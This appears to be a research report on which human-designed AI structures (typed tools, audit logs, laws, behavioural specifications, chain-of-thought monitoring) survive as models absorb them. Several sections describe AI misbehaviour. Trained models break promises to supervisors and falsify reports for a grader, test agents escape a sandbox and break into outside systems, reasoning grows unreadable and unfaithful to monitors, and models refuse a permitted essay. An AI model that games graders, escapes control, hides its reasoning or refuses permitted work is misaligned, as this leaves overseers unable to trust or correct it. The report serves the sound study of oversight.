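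These ratings are more favourable than the record of the past ten years, which suggests that the list should also include whether developers can cheaply test a candidate at the scale where they will use it. Stockfish's developers could play 60,000 games with their new network before adopting it. For data filters, small training runs rank the options well enough to replace large ones. Architectures and optimizers have neither advantage. Nobody can afford even a hundred full-size training runs as an experiment, and the differences between good candidates are often too small for short runs to detect reliably.

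Design search will probably change these components before trained networks replace them, because engineers can read a new formula and test it in stages. The most useful evidence on learned optimizers would be a comparison of Celo2 and Muon on a model with tens of billions of parameters, with equal tuning and running time.

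## Which hand-built parts are kept for reasons other than performance?

Some hand-built parts could stay even if a learned version did the job better. Developers keep them because someone has to answer for a decision, because many companies have built on a shared format, or because a law requires a record or human control. Hand-designed architectures and optimizers, by contrast, can be kept on performance alone, since learned ones have rarely done clearly better.

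### Accountability: reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023). These explanations help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit, and make discrimination easier to detect.

A hand-built scorecard makes it simple to find the main reason for a refusal. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 60 points and awards up to 40 for payment history, 30 for low debt and 30 for a long credit history. An applicant who gets 10, 20 and 25 has 55 points and is refused. The applicant lost 30 points on payment history, 10 on debt and 5 on length of history, so payment history is the main reason. In a neural network, the effect of a late payment can depend on every other input, so the lender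 has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can give different answers.

The law doesn't require a scorecard, though. In 2022 the CFPB advised that the duty to give reasons applied equally to "black-box" models that lenders themselves might not understand, according to the law firm Venable (2023). In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders couldn't pick a reason from its sample form if that wasn't the real one, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023).

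The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal left the underlying statute and regulation in place, so lenders still have to give specific reasons. But they no longer have the regulator's explicit statement of how the duty applies to AI. In a later withdrawal, the CFPB said it would issue guidance only where necessary and would reduce compliance burdens, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers*.

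### Interfaces: the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard format for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that lists the tool's parameters and their types. The model picks a tool, and the agent's software sends the tool's name and arguments to the server.

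A shared format saves a lot of work. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory alone. Connecting 20 agents to all of them could take 19,000 custom connectors. With MCP, each agent and each server implements the format once, for a total of 970 implementations.

The same arrangement makes the format hard to replace. A company can give its own model a new tokenizer, but a new tool format is useful only if other companies adopt it too. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) points out that changing a server's behavior starts to get expensive once another team builds on it. A learned format that saved a few tokens per call would have to justify rewriting software at thousands of organizations.

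MCP still changes. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a major revision in July, when developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. The revision removed the opening handshake and session identifiers so that any copy of a server can handle any request, which broke some existing software. The maintainers also promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, because companies need to know that what they build will keep working (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

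A format that other systems depend on changes more slowly, and people have to coordinate the change. AI could weaken this barrier by making it easy to rewrite old servers for a new format, but people would still have to agree on the format.

### A refund agent, with and without a typed tool

A typed tool is a named action whose parameters have fixed types, such as a whole number or a date. Anthropic's April 2026 advice on scaffolds is mostly to remove structure, but it recommends giving an action its own typed tool when the action needs a security check, a display for the user or a log. A command line lets a model do almost anything, but it gives the scaffold "only a command string", which looks the same for every kind of action. Actions that are hard to undo are often good candidates for a typed tool, which can require the user's confirmation. A typed tool can also include its own checks.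 For example, a file-editing tool can block changes to a file that has changed since the model last read it.

An imaginary online shop has two refund agents. One can run any command on a computer that holds the password for the payment system. It writes and runs a script called fix_orders.py, which sends a customer $400. The other agent has only a tool called issue_refund, which takes an order number, an amount and a reason. Ordinary code on the server checks that the customer paid at least that much, and holds any refund over $100 until an employee approves it.

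| An auditor's question | Command line | Typed tool |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent try to do? | Run fix_orders.py, which the auditor must find and read | Refund $400 on a particular order |
| What limit applied? | None, or a sentence in the agent's instructions | $100, in code with a dated history |
| Who approved it? | Perhaps someone who saw only the script's name | A named employee who saw the amount |
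| What did the system refuse? | Failed commands, mixed with everything else | Each rejected refund and its amount |
| Why did the agent do it? | The model's own account | The model's own account |

The payment company's records would show the $400 either way, so the typed tool mainly adds evidence about limits, approvals and refused attempts. It doesn't make the model's stated reason more reliable.

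MCP supports most of this design. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs and treats an out-of-range value as an error that the model can read and correct. A server can also pause a call to request confirmation. The tool's name now travels in a header, so a company's gateway can authorize or block a call without reading the rest of the message. But the specification only recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls. The July revision also began phasing out MCP's logging feature, so a company needs another way to keep audit records.

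The boundary also has to be complete. If the second agent could use a command line with the payment password, it could bypass the tool. If the limit applied to each call rather than to the whole order, the agent could send $400 in four refunds of $100.

Anthropic adds that having a second model check each command, as in Claude Code's auto mode, can reduce the need for typed tools. It recommends this only where users trust the general direction of the task, and says dedicated tools can still be worthwhile for some high-stakes actions. A second model might catch a suspicious $80 refund that a higher fixed limit would miss, but the fixed limit gives the same result every time, and the shop can show it to an auditor.

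### Regulation: logs, oversight and audits

Several laws assume that a system has records, controls or human supervisors that someone can examine separately from the model.

| Law | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as credit assessment | Automatic logs and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Automatic logs and human oversight | 2 August 2028 |
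| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports, usually within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. The first compliance date was originally 2 August 2026, National Law Review reports, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it.

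The same regulation gives companies a reason to keep old designs. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that replaced a hand-built component with a learned one could lose the exemption, even if the new component worked better.

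The three US state laws cover AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California shortens its 15-day deadline to 24 hours when deaths may be imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework.

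The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring that an auditor with no financial interest in the developer have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

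None of these state laws requires a particular filter or scaffold. But New York and Illinois require a developer's framework to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight mechanisms, which implies that those mechanisms exist outside the model. A developer whose controls existed only in the weights would have much less to show an auditor than one with separate permission rules and logs.

Aviation is stricter about the software itself. Conventional certification traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A neural network has no particular lines of code for each requirement, so engineers need other evidence that it is safe, or a conventional component that limits what it can do. Waymo's separate safety layer plays a similar role in driving software. The EU's 2026 regulation requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take into account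 the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and oversight.

### When a rule stays but no longer decides

A law or contract can keep a hand-built component in a system after a learned part has taken over its decisions. The component is then retained only nominally, since retention is real only if the component still changes decisions. For example, a lender would be keeping a standard form of reasons only nominally if it scored applicants with a neural network and then chose the closest reason on the form.

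Human oversight can become nominal in the same way. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises. A log can record that an employee clicked "approve" without showing whether the employee had read the request.

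McAteer expects permissions, identity, trust and legibility to remain after models absorb the rest of the scaffold, because a model that absorbed its own permissions would have "dissolved" them. That is a good reason to keep permissions outside the weights. But he also predicts that agents will learn from users' corrections when to interrupt and which decisions need approval. A learned policy could then decide what appears on the approval screen, even if the screen itself remains.

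These tests help to tell the two kinds of retention apart:

| Test | Real retention | Nominal retention |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the refund limit from $100 to $50 | Refunds between $50 and $100 now wait for approval | Almost nothing changes |
| Check where the rule's inputs come from | The shop's records supply them | The model picks the category that decides which rule applies |
| Add deliberate errors to the requests | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers approve most of them |
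| Correct the stated reason for a credit refusal and score the applicant again | The score rises clearly | The score hardly moves |
| Look for other ways to take the action | There are none | A command line reaches the same system |

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive. If an agent is right 99% of the time, even a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of its requests. Planting errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment on auto mode, gives better evidence. Similarly, a limit that never blocks anything may still be working, because the model may have learned that requests above it fail.

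### The case that these layers mostly slow useful systems

Critics can point out that much of this structure has definite drawbacks and uncertain benefits. Anthropic warns that outdated scaffold structure can hold a model back. EU lawmakers said they made their 2026 changes partly because the compliance burden was heavier than expected, which they blamed on late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Illinois adopted its audit requirement before many people were qualified to do the audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the wait until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise.

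How much time a layer takes depends on how often it interrupts the work. If the invented shop handled 10,000 refunds a month and an employee took three minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take 500 hours. If only 2% were above $100, reviewing just those would take 10 hours. Anthropic's reversibility criterion saves time in a similar way, by reserving confirmation for actions that are hard to undo.

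The objection is most convincing against nominal layers, which take time and prevent little harm. For example, an employee who signs off on 10,000 refunds without reading them provides hardly any protection. The objection is much weaker against a spending limit that runs in milliseconds or a log that nobody needs until something goes wrong. Even a nominal layer may produce the only record of what happened, so a company should make sure something else keeps that record before removing the layer.

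## Does a written behavioural specification stay a stable anchor as training changes?

A behavioural specification is a published text that describes how a model should behave. The text changes only when its owners edit it, but its effect on the model can change with training. It affects the model through training data and graders that are mostly learned themselves, and training for other goals can weaken that effect. A company could therefore keep its specification after it has stopped influencing how the model behaves.

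### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and the current version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company arranged the new version around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care. The Spec also has a chain of command that ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule applies that no user or developer can override. The policy against abuse is only a default, so a user who asks for a comic insult can have one.

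Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the specification, dozens of employees have contributed text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Staff usually aim to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do. The specification has been revised five times since September 2025, counting the October rewrite and the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

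Several revisions removed guidance that newer models no longer needed. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but they now learn this through reinforcement learning. In August 2026 OpenAI deleted guidance for models that predate reasoning. In October it retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). As with Claude Code's system prompt, text that makes up for a model's weakness tends to go first, while firm safety boundaries stay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions before and after the October rewrite and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the rewrite may be less radical than its new headings suggest. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with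 hard cases.

Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes it as an 84-page document written primarily for Claude. OpenAI writes mainly for people, although most of its *Model Spec* (2025) consisted of direct instructions to the model. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the constitution's main author, and the company asks current Claude models for feedback on it.

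SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply its first constitution, from 2023, to new situations. The new constitution explains the reasons behind its values. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* quotes Anthropic as arguing that models should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Anthropic still kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine rules with judgement, but Anthropic relies more on explanation and OpenAI more on ranked instructions.

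### How the text reaches the weights

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers using a principle picked at random from a written list, and rewrote them. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model for reinforcement learning on those comparisons. People wrote the principles and still judged which answers were helpful, but no longer had to label which were harmful.

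Two years later, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to recall a safety specification. The model first received the relevant part of the specification with each request and reasoned about how it applied. A grader that also had this text selected the best examples. OpenAI then removed the text from the prompts and trained the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it had to learn the content. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the grader scored the answers without access to the reasoning.

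According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic's current approach again uses its constitution directly in training, both to generate synthetic data and to rank responses.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) includes an example that helps show where learned components interpret the specification. A developer has set up a bot that must answer with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. Guo and Wolfe wrote the case as a test, but a company could train a model on similar ones.

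| Step | In the haiku case | Who interprets the text |
|---|---|---|
| People write a clause | Higher-ranked instructions take priority | People |
| A model writes training cases | A developer allows one haiku and a user wants three | The model that writes the cases |
| A grader scores answers | One haiku scores well, three score badly | The grader |
| An optimizer updates the weights | The one-haiku answer becomes more likely | Nobody, since the optimizer uses only the scores |
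| The trained model meets a new case | A user asks a one-sentence bot for a long list | The trained model, usually without the text in front of it |

If the grader misreads a clause, the model learns that misreading. Replacing the grader with a newer model can also change how the clause is applied, even if its wording stays the same.

### Stress-testing the text

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests on which a specification gives conflicting or unclear guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, including versions in which the user clearly preferred one. This produced over 410,000 requests.

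Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and scored every answer on it. The standard deviation of these scores measured how much the models disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models check answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. A majority of judges found a problem with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of faults in the Spec's text. For example, the Spec required models to assume good intentions but also to avoid helping with harm, so both helping and refusing could violate it.

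Training could also explain some of these failures, because all five models came from the same company. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The Spec allowed models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion, and included a similar example in which a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing. The Spec therefore arguably called for writing the essay, and training failed to produce that behaviour.

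The judges also disagreed with each other. Out of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% and o3 with 35.5%. The two agreed on only 67.5% of answers, so a developer who replaced one with the other as a training grader would change about a third of the verdicts. That share would probably be much lower on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones. Most of the disagreements they examined came from different interpretations of the Spec rather than from oversights. For example, one response outlined a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. It contained no falsehoods, so o3 accepted it, but Claude rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established theories.

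### How often models follow the text

Models follow their specifications on most ordinary requests. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Claude's earlier constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on political manipulation and regulated advice.

Guo and Wolfe's newer test has 596 prompts that cover every text-only policy in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, with access to the Spec and a short rubric for the prompt. An answer counted as compliant if its median score was at least 6.

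| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Part of the improvement comes from grading older models against a Spec that OpenAI revised after training them, but Guo and Wolfe believe most of it is real. Compliance did not clearly rise after GPT-5, though with 596 prompts, a two-point difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so its top score may partly reflect agreement with its own interpretation of the Spec.

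The prompts are simple everyday requests, not long agent tasks or attempts to trick the model. An 89% score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave when following the Spec conflicts with completing a difficult job.

### When the grader wants something else

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such conflicts. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this well, because graders usually reward the behaviour developers want.

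The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on thousands of synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If R is the share of answers in that style, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

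where R₁ comes from the copy whose grader prefers the style and R₂ from the copy whose grader prefers the opposite. A positive result means that the model follows the grader more than the users. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right target in nearly every test, except that the user-pleasing model often seemed to favour the grader slightly.

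They then tested four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages followed the grader more, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

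Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the preferences were swapped | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

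The 87% was close to the late model's rate before training on any of the documents, so the documents about task completion didn't create the dishonesty. The larger change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

Learning what OpenAI's leadership wanted did little to stop the late model from breaking its promise, which is a worrying result for a written specification. Safety training might have changed this, and the tested models were not the o3 that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training could teach a reward-seeking model only which behaviour gets rewarded in which setting.

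The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it during a training course and did not find it. The test used versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3's training.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

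Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

The Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows from evolutionary biology, helps to explain how a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it directly. In its simplest form,

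$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training favours the answer, and a bar marks an average. The trait spreads if it is more common among the answers that training favours.

Suppose a company has enough compute for 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across its environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be useful in up to 1,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in at most 10 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards can be useful in all 10,000 attempts however many environments there are, so variety gives it an advantage over narrower habits. *Physics of RL* finds the same effect in a toy model. With varied enough training, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

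However, doing what the developers intend also works across environments, so variety alone doesn't explain why reward-seeking would beat it, but grading errors could. Suppose graders reward the intended behaviour in 95% of tasks and something else in the rest. Pleasing the grader always earns the reward, while following the developers' intentions earns it 95% of the time. If each round of training changed the two strategies' shares in proportion to their rewards, grader-pleasing would grow from 1% to about 63% in 100 rounds.

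Real training is much messier, and a model can mix both strategies. But the example shows why a small, consistent error in the grader could matter more than a large amount of specification text. One possible remedy is to make graders apply the specification more accurately in the tasks where models get most of their training.

### Do explained reasons generalize better than rules?

Anthropic argues for explaining rules to a model because no list of them can cover every situation, and a model that has learned the reasons should do better in situations the list misses. OpenAI agrees that models need judgement, but argues that intelligence can't settle trade-offs that people disagree about. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the public would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would determine what the words meant.

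OpenAI's training on beneficial traits offers some evidence that good behaviour can generalize. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction from people) in realistic scenarios, which improved results on several alignment benchmarks. In Samyani and Jozdien's replication, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B improved in subject areas outside its training and became harder to push into a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less, perhaps because the synthetic data was not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

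These experiments rewarded traits rather than explaining them, though, and didn't compare explanations with rules. A better test would train one copy of a model on a list of rules and another on the reasons for those rules, with the same number of examples, and compare the two copies on cases that neither text covers.

Even if explanations generalize better, they make compliance harder to check. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is easier to test whether a model ever produces a certain kind of content than whether it has balanced two principles well. Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more examples where judges disagree, which would make a specification more like a rulebook.

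### Training input, yardstick and promise

Developers can use a specification to guide training, evaluate models and make promises to the public. Replacing hand-designed parts of training with learned ones affects each use differently.

The specification's role in training is its most vulnerable one. A checker for mathematics or code rewards correct results without applying the specification, so as companies train more with such checkers, the text guides a smaller share of the updates. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the October Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. More training could instead strengthen the specification's influence if graders applied it to agent tasks as well as conversations.

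The specification is more stable as a standard for evaluating models, because training a model doesn't change the text. It is still hard to apply, because learned judges disagree and a reward-seeking model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. Guo and Wolfe partly address the disagreement by having people label sample answers and checking that the grader, using each rubric, gives the same verdict. Those human labels are an anchor, like the fixed standards that keep learned rubrics from drifting.

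When training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI sometimes changes the behaviour and sometimes revises the Spec to match. Revising the Spec can be reasonable, since the text may be wrong, but it means that a rising compliance score doesn't always show that the model improved.

Letting models help with specifications and their tests adds to this risk. GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics for OpenAI's compliance test, and Claude models comment on the constitution that shapes their successors. Suppose a model suggests softer wording for a clause it often breaks, people approve it, and the next model trains on the new version and suggests another small change. Each edit might look harmless, yet after ten rounds the clause could mean something quite different. People can see these edits, unlike a change in the weights, but to notice the gradual change they would have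 to compare the text with a much older version as well as the previous one.

Learned training makes the promise harder for outsiders to verify, though it doesn't weaken the promise. A company could respond to public criticism by editing its specification without changing its model. Chan therefore proposes that developers regularly publish test results, serious violations and a description of how they enforce the specification. He warns that pressure to report good results could lead companies to make their specifications vaguer or leave out behaviour that is hard to train.

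The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to submit their specifications to the AI Office. However, Chan finds that developers probably have to document adherence only for behaviour linked to systemic risks, such as manipulation.

Some promises don't depend on a model's weights. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. The company can keep or break that promise however it trains its models, and an auditor could check it by reading the messages.

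## Which alignment methods fail if human-designed structure disappears?

Methods that rely on a person or a separate program reading language inside the system are most at risk. A model's written reasoning and the messages between agents stay readable only if training leaves them in words, whereas a behavioural specification keeps its wording however training changes. Methods that check actions from outside the model are less at risk, but they miss more problems.

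### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps of their reasoning, before they act or answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model reads this text and flags signs of unwanted plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. A hard task may force the model to reason in writing, or the model may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. Training can change that tendency, so monitoring is more reliable when the model can't do the task without written reasoning.

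That necessity comes from the Transformer's layout. Information moves up through the layers and can return to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. DeepSeek-V4 has 61 layers, so if each layer counts as one step, a chain of reasoning can be at most 61 steps long before it has to pass through a token. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can be about 61,000 steps long, but it passes through the text 1,000 times.

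Korbak and colleagues conclude that sufficiently difficult reasoning must leave some information in the text, but not that people can always understand it. Models reason in readable language mainly because they first learned to write from human text, and reinforcement learning that rewards only final results does nothing to keep their reasoning readable.

Without this text, developers could miss serious incidents. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later said that its current monitoring system, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

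### Reasoning in vectors

Coconut, a method that Meta researchers introduced in 2024, was an early demonstration that a language model can reason without writing words. It changes what the model receives as its next input:

$$\text{written reasoning: } x_{t+1} = e(w_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1} = h_t$$

Here h is the vector that the last layer produces, w is the token the model picks from it, e(w) is that token's vector, and x is the next input. Coconut skips the choice of a token and feeds h back in as x. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. On a logic test, Coconut's accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics, it was 34.1%, compared with 42.9%, though Coconut needed about a third as many steps.

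These vectors are attractive because they can carry far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could carry 65,536, although a model might use only a little of that. But the vectors slow training, because a model can process all the tokens of a known text at once but has to compute the vectors one after another.

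Recurrent depth is a smaller change. The model runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token, so it can do more computation for each one. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down its longer reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found no confirmed case of a leading model that reasons entirely in vectors.

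### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

Monitoring has weakened anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much the model's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without written reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take a skilled person 30.9 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same success rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure.

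Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. OpenAI gave models instructions such as using only lowercase letters in their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented low scores on such tests as reassuring.

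The institute says the text that Astra does write is still mostly understandable, though it is compressed and contains more phrases with no clear meaning. Most of the drop came from short or empty reasoning, and much of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared when comparing reasoning of equal length. One exception was a set of health questions in which the patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers but its reasoning gave an unrelated justification, so a monitor had little chance of detecting the influence.

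Much of this is absorption. Astra's weights do work that earlier models had to do in text, so monitoring has suffered even though nobody removed the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without text when their base model predicts text better, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with prediction. Pre-training aims to improve prediction, so ordinary progress would keep weakening chain-of-thought monitoring.

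*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review, doubts that ordinary progress explains the whole drop. Given Astra's general ability, the critic would have expected 5 to 9 minutes on the mathematics test, not 30.9. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it didn't grade the reasoning directly to any significant degree, and quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the improved control. The critic's view is more hopeful in one way, because developers could find and remove a specific cause.

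Other developers report similar trouble. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though still legible. They also say that Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models.

### AI 2027's forecast of unreadable reasoning

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional leading company adds vector-based reasoning and memory to its models in March 2027. That month hasn't arrived, so the forecast hasn't been tested yet. Recurrent depth in Astra would be a step toward vector-based reasoning, but the scenario describes vectors that carry thoughts from one step to the next, as in Coconut.

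It is hard to say whether March 2027 is still a good guess. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. At those rates, the progress the scenario expected in the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would take until sometime between late 2027 and early 2028. But *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's contribution to the speed of research might be five months ahead of the scenario. The date is also for a single design change, which might not follow either trend.

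The scenario also gives no probability for this event, so nobody can score the forecast properly. A forecaster who watched only for a switch to vectors would have missed the weakening that has already happened in models that still write text.

### Task decomposition and Comprehensive AI Services

Some alignment proposals divide work between modules so that people can inspect each one. In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Some of these services could design new AI systems. No single system would need broad, long-term goals, and people would decide how to combine the services.

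Task decomposition applies a similar idea to hard questions. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, a person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. This training deliberately removes the separate steps from the finished model, but the steps must be readable while a person is supervising the production of training answers.

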